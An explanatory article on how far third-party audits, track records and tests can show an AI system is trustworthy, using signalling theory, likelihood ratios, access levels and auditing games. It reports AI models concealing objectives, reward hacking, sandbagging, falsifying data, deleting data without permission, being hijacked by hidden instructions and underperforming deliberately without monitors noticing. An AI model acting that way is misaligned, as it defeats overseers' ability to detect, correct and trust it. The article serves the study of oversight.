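# Third-party audits, safety track records and open code as evidence that an AI system can be trusted

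## What makes a signal of trustworthiness informative

People increasingly rely on artificial intelligence (AI) systems they cannot examine, as when a hospital chooses a diagnostic assistant or a ministry buys a chatbot. The developer (the company or group that builds the system) holds most of the relevant information, and much of it takes specialist knowledge to interpret. Outsiders therefore use signals, which are observable facts that should change their estimate of how likely a system is to be safe.

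Three common signals of trustworthiness are third-party audits, track records and published code. In a third-party audit, an organisation independent of the developer and its customers checks the developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria to find out whether what the developer says about safety is true. A track record compares a system's failures with how much it has been used, which is evidence of how often it goes wrong in practice. When a developer publishes a system's code, the question is whether outsiders can tell from it what the system will do.

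Audits have drawn the most attention lately. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. But no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). The label "audited" is therefore weak evidence on its own, and readers need a way to judge how much weight to give it.

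### Trust and trustworthiness

The most common definition of trust in AI is a user's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of an automated system when the outcome is uncertain. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) takes this definition from the researchers Lee and See. A system is trustworthy if it is safe and reliable for a stated use, whatever anyone believes about it. The use matters because a model that drafts good marketing copy may be unfit to decide which patients a doctor sees first.

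People's trust in an AI system can differ widely from its trustworthiness. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which users' own expertise and personality predicted their trust in AI, though neither changes the system itself. Lee and See call trust that matches trustworthiness "calibrated trust", which *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) treats as the ideal. People misuse a system they trust too much and fail to use one they trust too little.

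Trust that matches a model's trustworthiness only by luck is not worth much. Under the stricter test in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), trust is warranted only if changing the model's trustworthiness would change the trust. Take a user who trusts a product because its interface looks polished. Polished interfaces tend to go with good models, because a well-funded developer can afford both. But the user would trust a worse model just as much if it had the same interface. The interface is weak evidence, and it stops being evidence once developers notice that polish attracts customers, because careless developers can buy it too.

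*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) places signals on a continuum by how easily they can be faked. It judges that most existing signals of trustworthiness are towards the end where the signal can be present without the trustworthiness. Its examples include expert testimony and performance on specific test sets. This is a problem for audits, which consist largely of expert testimony and test results, and it suggests that how an audit reaches its conclusion matters more than the fact that an expert reached one.

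### Model, system and developer

A claim that "the AI is safe" should also specify whether it refers to the model, the system or the developer. The model is the trained component, and its weights (the numbers learned in training) determine how it responds to an input. The system is the model plus the software around it, such as standing instructions, output filters and any tools the model can use. The developer is the organisation, including its staff, security and decision-making practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts companies as developers if they train models from scratch or significantly extend models' capabilities, but not if they only build other companies' models into products.

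Evidence about a model, the system built around it or the organisation responsible for it does not automatically carry over to the other two. A model that behaves well when it can only produce text may do damage once a system gives it control of an email account. A model with known weaknesses may still be acceptable behind good filters. A model the public never uses can also cause harm, for instance if the developer uses it internally or someone steals its weights. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a partial unit of analysis, such as one component tested in isolation, as enough to judge the whole system and the organisation. Many safety claims seem open to this objection, because the model is usually the easiest part to test.

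### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, studied markets where sellers know more than buyers, using second-hand cars as his example ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). Owners learn how good their cars are by driving them, but buyers cannot tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, and owners of good cars have little reason to sell.

In his numerical version, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. At any price p up to 2, however, only owners whose cars have a quality below p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which a buyer values at only three quarters of p. Cutting the price does not help, because it drives out the better cars that remain, so nobody buys at any price.

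AI developers face a similar pressure. Brundage and colleagues point out that responsible developers spend more on safety, while less cautious ones can make similar claims for less money. The analogy is imperfect because a car's owner knows whether it is a lemon, but an AI developer may not know whether its own system is safe. Disclosure can give outsiders the information the developer already has, but new investigation is needed to reduce the uncertainty they share.

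*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a small laboratory market of this kind. Participants worked through three tasks, including spotting deceptive hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could hand the decision to an AI system chosen from a pool. The experiment varied the share of low-quality systems, or lemons, in the pool and how much participants could see about each system. With no information, participants used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and they learned only slightly from round to round. Showing each system's accuracy, one of the two scores that made up its quality, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling of the number of lemons, although the benefit shrank when lemons made up most of the pool.

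Participants with full information, who saw both scores, avoided the lemons. But they delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating everything. Good information therefore does not guarantee calibrated trust. The labels in this experiment were also true by design, whereas a buyer in a real market must first decide whether to believe the label.

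In theory, honest sellers could solve the problem by disclosing their quality. If buyers can verify quality and disclosure costs nothing, the best seller discloses, then the next best, and so on until buyers can infer that a seller who stays silent is the worst. Erlei and colleagues note that this unravelling is often incomplete in practice, because sellers disclose selectively, obscure bad news or add complexity. An AI developer, for example, can publish the benchmarks on which its model does well and say little about the rest. It also has good reason to withhold some information, such as details that would help an attacker.

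Akerlof listed several institutions that arise to make up for what buyers don't know. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, brand names let disappointed customers punish the seller by shopping elsewhere, and licences certify skill. The uninformed side can also act to get information. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) describes how insurers offer a choice between full cover at a high premium and partial cover at a lower one, so that customers reveal their risk by their choice. A hospital could try something similar by asking which AI developers will accept liability for errors, and at what price.

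### Costly signals

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked when an informed party's actions can carry information. In his model, an employer can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2. Reaching education level y costs less able workers y in money and effort, and able workers only y/2. Education does not raise productivity in the example.

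Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least some level y* of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who studies to that level ends up with 2 − y*, which is more than 1 only if y* is below 1. An able worker ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 only if y* is below 2. So when y* is between 1 and 2, only able workers study, and the employer can tell the two groups apart. If y* is below 1 everyone studies, and if it is above 2 no one does, so in either case education tells the employer nothing about ability.

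Spence states as a critical assumption that signalling costs must be negatively correlated with productive capability. Applied to AI, this means a signal separates safe developers from unsafe ones only if unsafe developers find it harder to send. A high price alone is not enough. If an audit costs every developer a million dollars and anyone who pays will pass, it separates rich developers from poor ones. An audit helps if an unsafe developer could pass it only by fixing its system or by mounting an elaborate deception.

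Spence notes that a characteristic may be a signal for some jobs and not for others. Similarly, a security certificate that careless developers struggle to get could still have no bearing on whether a model gives sound medical advice. In Spence's model, employers correct their beliefs because they find out, after hiring, how productive people are. Serious AI failures may be rare or hard to trace to their cause, so a mistaken belief about what passing an audit means could last a long time.

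### The likelihood ratio

Spence's example sorts people perfectly, and real signals don't. Some unsafe systems pass audits and some safe ones fail. The likelihood ratio measures how well a signal sorts: it is the probability of seeing the signal if the system is safe, divided by the probability of seeing it if the system is unsafe. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a simple form in terms of odds:

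odds of safety after the signal = odds of safety before it × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 50% chance is odds of 1.

Suppose that half of all systems are safe, and that 95% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones pass a certain audit. Out of 1,000 systems, 475 safe ones and 300 unsafe ones pass, so a pass raises the probability that a system is safe from 50% to about 61%. If a stricter audit still passes 95% of safe systems but only 10% of unsafe ones, a pass raises the probability to about 90%. The likelihood ratio, by which a pass multiplies the odds of safety, is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, for the first audit and 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, for the second.

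| Unsafe systems that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of safety after a pass | Probability of safety after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 61% | 11% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 90% | 5% |
| 1% | 95 | 99% | 5% |

Safe systems pass equally often in every row, so the rows differ only in how often unsafe systems pass. Raising the pass rate of safe systems from 95% to 100% in the lax audit would raise the probability that a system that passed is safe only from 61% to 62.5%. The pass rate of safe systems is therefore the wrong number for a developer to advertise. A fail in the lax audit is also more informative than a pass. A pass raises the probability that a system is safe from 50% to 61%, while a fail lowers it to 11%, because so few safe systems fail.

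The probability that a system is safe after passing an audit also depends on how common safe systems are to begin with. If only one system in ten is safe, a pass in the strict audit raises the probability to about 51%, which is too low to justify relying on the system in an operating theatre. If nine in ten are safe, a pass in the lax audit raises the probability to 93%, an increase of only three percentage points.

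How informative a signal is depends on the whole process by which it reaches the public, not only on the test. Suppose a developer can approach three auditors, each as strict as the one above, and publish a single pass. If the three results are independent, an unsafe system now has a 27% chance of getting at least one pass, and the probability that a system with a published pass is safe falls from 90% to about 79%. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

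Nobody knows how often unsafe systems pass audits. Measuring this would require giving auditors systems already known to be unsafe, perhaps with flaws planted on purpose, and counting how many they catch. Without such a test, people have to estimate the rate from how the audit works. Dividing systems into safe and unsafe is also a simplification, since safety is a matter of degree and depends on the use. The ratio is still useful without precise numbers, because estimating it requires asking how an unsafe system could have obtained the same signal.

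### Who checks, and what kind of check

How informative a check is depends partly on who does it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard that defines terms for checking things against requirements, distinguishes three kinds of check. In a first-party check, the provider examines its own product. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a bank that tests a model before buying it. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no such interest. Under the standard, a check by an outside consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control is still first-party.

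The first party usually sees the most but also has the most to gain from a good result. The second party wants the truth but often sees little more than the public does. Third parties avoid the obvious conflicts of interest, though they may lack the access they need and may depend on the developer for their fees.

The terms "evaluation" and "audit" are easily confused. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example how often it gives usable answers to questions about building weapons. It produces a measurement, and someone still has to decide what result would be good enough. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses AI systems and the organisations behind them. An audit gathers evidence, which may include evaluations, to determine how far the developer meets requirements set beforehand. Because audits differ greatly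 in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

A certificate is a certifying body's formal statement that a product or organisation meets a list of requirements. Most people see the statement but not the evidence behind it. If the list omits a danger, systems with that danger can earn the certificate as easily as safe ones.

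ISO/IEC also distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An auditor can verify that a model refused 98% of a set of dangerous requests in March. But a hospital usually cares about whether the model will be safe to use there next year, and the auditor can at best validate that claim.

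## How an independent audit works and what access it needs

An audit begins with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as a developer's claim that the public version of its model will not help anyone carry out a cyberattack. Before testing this, an auditor has to settle what counts as help, which version of the model to examine and what the developer must hand over. The steps below largely follow a procedure that Brundage and colleagues propose, based on practice in fields such as financial auditing and aviation.

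### From the claim to the conclusion

"Will not help" is too vague to test. The auditor and the developer might replace it with a narrower claim, for instance that skilled testers with three weeks and an ordinary account cannot get working attack code from the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that verifying a trivial claim, such as a company's statement that it thought about safety before release, is of little use. They therefore want auditors to also apply outside criteria from regulations, industry practice and the developer's published policies. In January 2026 they found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.

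The auditor should write down the criteria before seeing any results. Otherwise, an auditor who finds eight successful attacks can decide afterwards that eight is acceptable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the investigator keeps a starting assumption until the evidence against it passes a fixed threshold. The paper compares this assumption to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. The choice of presumption matters most when there is little evidence. When a hurried audit finds no problems, the developer passes if the model was presumed safe and fails if it was presumed unsafe. Presuming that the model is unsafe therefore gives the developer a reason to offer more time and better access.

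The scope sets which risks and parts of the company the auditor will examine. Brundage and colleagues list four groups of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. A badly drawn scope can make an audit misleading even if every statement in it is true. Developers usually run many models, including research models and versions for particular customers, and the auditor may see only those that behave most safely. In the cyberattack example, a finding about the public chatbot would not cover a version that the developer's own engineers use without filters.

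The two sides then agree on a contract that specifies what the auditor may examine, how the auditor may store and use it, and who settles disputes. The developer should also promise not to keep the auditor's test questions or train on them, because a model trained on the questions will do well on them however it behaves elsewhere. Auditors can put distinctive marker text in the questions to help them detect later whether a model was trained on them. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume that the withheld information is unfavourable. Otherwise, an unsafe developer could pass by refusing the access that would expose it.

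The auditor next gathers evidence, using methods described below, and compares it with the criteria. The comparison takes judgement, because when testers fail to break the safeguards, the safeguards may work or the testers may have lacked skill or time. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their methods and reasoning well enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat the main steps.

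The developer then reads a draft and can correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to the preliminary conclusions. For example, it might fairly point out that the testers attacked an outdated filter. But it can also press for softer wording, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document its responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. Developers may also fix problems before the results come out. This is good for safety, but readers of a clean report may not know how many faults the auditor first found.

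The final report should state the scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the level of assurance, the conclusion and the reasoning behind it. Readers can easily mistake "we found no working attack in three weeks of testing" for "the model is safe", which is a much broader conclusion.

Auditors should also specify when their conclusions lapse. Brundage and colleagues propose tying each conclusion to a specific model version, safety configuration and means of user access. If any of these changes materially, the conclusion would be downgraded or flagged until someone reviews it. They suggest examining things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, reviewing training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring the system's behaviour automatically. There is no agreed threshold yet for what counts as a material change. Developers update their systems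 so often that a strict threshold could void conclusions within weeks, but a lax one would let an old audit cover what is in effect a new system.

### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of leading AI developers, divides the work of outside assessors into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

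Confirmation means checking the developer's work. The simplest way is to rerun its tests, usually those with surprising results or with scores close to a danger threshold. Reruns can expose mistakes in the original testing, or show that a small change in a question's wording changes the score. The auditor needs a model nearly identical to the one the developer tested, along with the exact questions and scoring rules. Even then, the results vary somewhat because a model's outputs are partly random.

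Assessors can also review the design of a test without running it. They might find, for example, that a test of knowledge about dangerous microbes measures general microbiology and shows little about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. In what the Forum calls a holistic review, assessors examine the whole argument from the test results to the decision to release. One flaw they look for is treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. This kind of review is limited because it relies on documents, which describe how safeguards are supposed to work, not necessarily how they do.

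Robustness testing checks the developer's conclusions by using different methods from the developer's. METR, a research organisation, has its own tasks for measuring how well models can do AI research unaided. Apollo Research, another assessor, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Robustness testing also includes adversarial testing, in which assessors try to break the safeguards as a malicious user would, perhaps by leading the model step by step towards an answer it should refuse. The result depends heavily on the testers' skill. The Forum notes that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release, when many more people are trying to break the safeguards.

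Confirmation, which means rerunning a developer's tests, directly checks whether the developer misreported its results. But even a perfect rerun will miss any problem the tests can't detect. Only robustness testing, which uses a different method, is likely to reveal what the original tests miss.

Supplementation means that outside specialists or staff help the developer with its internal assessments, as when a biosecurity specialist designs tests for it. This may make the product safer, but it is weak evidence for outsiders. If the developer controls the work, it is a first-party check in ISO/IEC's terms. A developer that counts such people among its "external testers" may therefore overstate how much independent checking took place.

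### What each kind of access makes checkable

The standard terms for auditors' access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies them to AI. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the weights and the model's internal computations, and train the model further. Grey-box access is in between. For example, auditors might see the probabilities the model gave to possible outputs. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as training data, documents and internal test results. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to interview staff.

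| Kind of access | A claim it makes checkable | A claim that stays uncheckable without it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model refuses every dangerous request on a given list | The finished product, filters included, behaves as its documents describe |
| White-box | Further training does not bring out a dormant dangerous ability | The safeguards withstand attacks computed from the model's weights |
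| Training data | The data contain no private medical records | The model did not see the test questions during training |
| Documents | The developer finished its own safety tests before release | The published test results match the internal ones |
| Staff interviews | Employees know how to report a safety concern | Managers follow the release procedure when a deadline is close |

The kinds of access overlap more in practice than in the table. Internal messages, for instance, might also reveal how managers behave near a deadline. But each kind leaves gaps that more of the same will not fill. An auditor could send a model a million questions without learning whether the developer left a bad result out of its public report.

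Casper and colleagues gave several reasons why black-box access is not enough. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Black-box testing had proved unreliable at finding some failures, including backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying components separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it, and someone who stole the model's weights could run it without the filter. A developer that knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

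Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have. When an auditor sees a system produce a harmful answer, that is conclusive evidence that the system produced it, whereas other kinds of access give less conclusive evidence. Black-box tests also protect trade secrets, are cheap enough to repeat often, and still work after the developer changes its training methods. Cen and Alur accept that such tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice, but they think auditors often don't need access to the whole training process. Both papers hold that some audits need more than black-box access, and they differ mainly on how much more should be routine.

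Casper and colleagues reported in January 2024 that publicly known outside audits of the leading private models had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. In December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators still had only black-box access, though a few government institutes had seen more, including internal documents and the reasoning that models write out before answering. Researchers had also tried software that runs a test inside secure hardware, so that the developer and the auditor can each keep their information private, but only on small models not in commercial use. There was more progress on disclosure. Casper and colleagues had argued that interpreting an audit requires knowing what access the auditor had, and a new standard for evaluators, AEF-1, covers the disclosure of limits on access.

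### Auditing games

More access helps only if auditors can use it to find flaws. Researchers have tested this with auditing games, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. Because the organisers know what the flaw is, they can count how often auditors miss it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. This shows that people can uncover a concealed objective, but the result comes from one model and four teams.

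The game also did not use harmless models to test how often auditors raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included three harmless models among the five its auditors examined. The auditors had to identify which models were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during tests. They classified only one model correctly, accusing all three harmless models and clearing one of the two sandbaggers. When they were also allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the opposing team had built them to deceive.

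AuditBench is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour by training the model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the model it was auditing and usually had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

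The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another AI model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The next-best tools were also black-box tools that generated many varied inputs.

White-box tools did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but on models trained more strongly not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. One tool altered the model's internal computations to make it more honest, which cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads.

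These results are weaker evidence against white-box access than they might seem. Part of the problem was the agent's poor use of good evidence. In one case the planted behaviour was cheating on coding tests, and a white-box tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A skilled person might have followed the clue. The experiment also did not test documents or interviews. In Taylor and colleagues' game, the auditors did somewhat better once they could train the models. Some of the successful black-box tools required more control over the format of inputs than a chat window gives, so a contract that promises only "black-box access" may not include them.

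The success rates also allow a rough estimate of how much a pass should raise confidence that a model is safe. Suppose an auditor catches 58% of flawed models and passes every safe one. A safe model is then about 2.4 times as likely to pass as a flawed one (1/0.42), so a pass would raise a 50% chance that a model is safe to about 70%. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. At that rate the ratio is about 1.3, and a pass would raise the probability only to about 56%.

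Real audits could do better or worse than this. Human auditors may have weeks, internal documents and more skill than a small AI model. But the agent in AuditBench knew there was something to find, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that planted behaviours may be easier to detect than ones that emerge more diffusely. They also found that the same tool could help on one type of model and do nothing on another. Since nobody knows which type future models will resemble, a good result on one test bed may not carry over to them.

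### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). The levels rate the audit rather than safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with some filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says |
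| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; safety documents, decision records, samples of logs and training data; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; all relevant records and staff; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
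| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access to the organisation, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade checks or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

In the cyberattack example, an AAL-1 auditor would test the chatbot for a few weeks and read what the developer provided. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the developer's internal tests, check whether managers followed the release procedure and confirm that the audited model was the one in use. At AAL-3, the auditor would review major training and release decisions as they happened and could investigate anything that looked worrying. AAL-4 is meant for cases where the parties expect determined cheating, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

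Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. With very high uncertainty, they estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

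They do not consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 feasible yet. One problem is that an auditor at these levels must be confident that the developer has left out nothing important, and even small actions can have large consequences. An employee could switch off a safety feature or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. To rule out a secret training run, the auditor would have to account for how the company used its computing power, which is technically difficult.

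Auditors often most need the information that developers most need to protect. The Frontier Model Forum holds that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary and that training data and weights should be protected, whereas AAL-3 includes access to both. Cryptography might eventually ease this conflict. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets a developer prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data, but such proofs still take too much computation to be practical at this scale.

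Continuous monitoring is also hard, because some changes that matter take effect almost instantly. Auditors could work inside the company with the same access as employees, as American regulators do at major banks and nuclear power plants. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon.

### Objections to the scale

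The scale ranks audits by how much time and access the auditor gets, and nobody has measured whether audits at higher levels reach more accurate conclusions. Auditors with more time and access will probably miss less, although in AuditBench some tools that gave the agent more information about a model made it less accurate. Planting known flaws in AI systems and comparing which ones auditors find at each level would test the scale more fairly than counting months and documents.

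A single number also combines several things that can vary separately. One auditor might have full white-box access to a model but never speak to the staff, while another might interview all the staff but see only the model's outputs. Giving both audits the same level would hide this difference, and so would rating each by its weakest part. A hospital that cares mostly about the model's behaviour and an insurer that cares mostly about management would want to know which audit they were reading. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to describe their scope and limits in full, which would help, but many buyers will probably look only at the number.

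Calling AAL-1 engagements "audits" is also open to challenge. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that they would not qualify as audits under some other fields' standards, but include them because a few weeks of outside testing still provides meaningful evidence compared with a developer's self-assessment alone. This reason supports doing the testing more strongly than it supports calling it an audit. The public already tends to believe that financial audits guarantee the absence of fraud, which financial auditors don't promise, and could easily misunderstand AI audits in the same way.

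A more serious limitation is that AAL-1 and AAL-2 both assume the developer is not deliberately deceiving the auditor. A careless developer would struggle to pass an AAL-2 audit because its records would not match its practices, but a developer willing to hide a system or a training run might pass much more easily. A hospital worried about sloppy testing could therefore learn a good deal from an AAL-2 audit, while a government that suspects a developer of concealing a dangerous model would learn little.

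## What testing a model can and cannot show

Most of the evidence in an AI audit comes from tests that evaluators run on the model. Tests are much better at showing that a model can fail than at showing that it won't. If a medical chatbot recommends a lethal dose once in a test, the evaluator knows that it can. If every answer is safe, the evaluator learns only that the failure is probably rare, and needs more questions to show that it is rarer still.

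### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails at an unknown rate p. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which

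(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, an evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. For a system used a million times a day, that would mean up to 10,000 failures a day.

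| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Possible failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the test cannot show this. The chance that the rate is below the limit depends on both the test result and how likely a low rate seemed beforehand, so "95% confidence" does not mean that this chance is 95%.

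A few hundred trials can expose bad systems, but they barely separate good systems from very good ones. A system that fails once in 100 uses has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, while one that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 74% chance. A clean run therefore favours the better system by a likelihood ratio of about 15 to 1. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 97% chance of a clean run, so that result favours it over the once-in-1,000 system by only 1.3 to 1.

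A small test can easily miss a rare failure. Apollo Research gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a simulated research task in which the model could falsify data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data.

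### When the 3/n limit is too low

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the evaluator notices every failure. AI tests often break all of these assumptions.

Trials are independent if the result of one does not help predict the next. An evaluator who asks 30 questions ten times each has 300 results. But if the model always answers a given question the same way, the repeats add no information, and the limit is about 10% instead of 1%.

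A limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. Apollo ran another 20,000 trials in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate under those instructions is below 0.015%. Without the explanation, the measured rate was 0.17%, so applying the 0.015% limit to users who leave the explanation out would understate the risk more than tenfold.

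Malicious users are a particular problem because they search for failures and retry failed attacks. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. Some tests therefore measure success over repeated attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried to hijack Astra with instructions hidden in material the model was reading. It estimated a success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

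Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in normal use. OpenAI built many of its tests from difficult cases and warns that their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. To get closer to real use, it took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra carry out that step with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 serious cases (0.063% of tasks), such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would produce about 630 flags. This estimate is more useful than an upper limit, though OpenAI's engineers may use the model very differently from the public.

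The 3/n limit on the failure rate assumes that evaluators notice every failure, which is easy to forget. When a study finds no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the methods of detection were, and how many patients the study followed and for how long. If an AI evaluator's monitor catches only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. The evaluator may not know what share the monitor catches, especially if the failures it misses are the subtle ones.

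### Elicitation

Evaluators also test whether models have dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may still have it if the evaluator used poor prompts, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too early. Getting a model to show everything it can do is called elicitation.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would be able to break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts.

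GPT-6 Astra also broke in every time it completed a run, but it took much longer than the newer model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for the newer model. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures, even though the model could break in when given more time.

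AISI treats even these results as a minimum that better supporting software, larger budgets or a person steering the model could improve. In other work, AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing power changes how capable models appear and how fast the best ones seem to be improving. A chart of progress may therefore partly reflect how much computing power evaluators allowed.

But some features of Zero Energy made the task easier. The network had no security staff to respond to an attack, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. So a test result can overstate what a model could do against a real target, even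 if it also understates what the model could do with more help.

A model might also hide its abilities. OpenAI found that when researchers told Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without its monitors noticing. A model can therefore have a high ability even if it scores low and the monitor reports nothing wrong, though this finding does not show that Astra underperforms unprompted. The auditing games described earlier suggest that human investigators would often miss deliberate underperformance too.

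A claim that a model "could not" do something is only as strong as the effort behind the test. If the evaluator spent $50 per attempt and a criminal group could spend $5,000, dangerous and harmless models might both fail the test. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, so a failure would be little evidence that the model is harmless. Developers also have little commercial reason to pay for a thorough attempt to draw out a model's abilities when a low score lets them release it with fewer safeguards. An auditor should check the test's budget, time and tools as carefully as the score.

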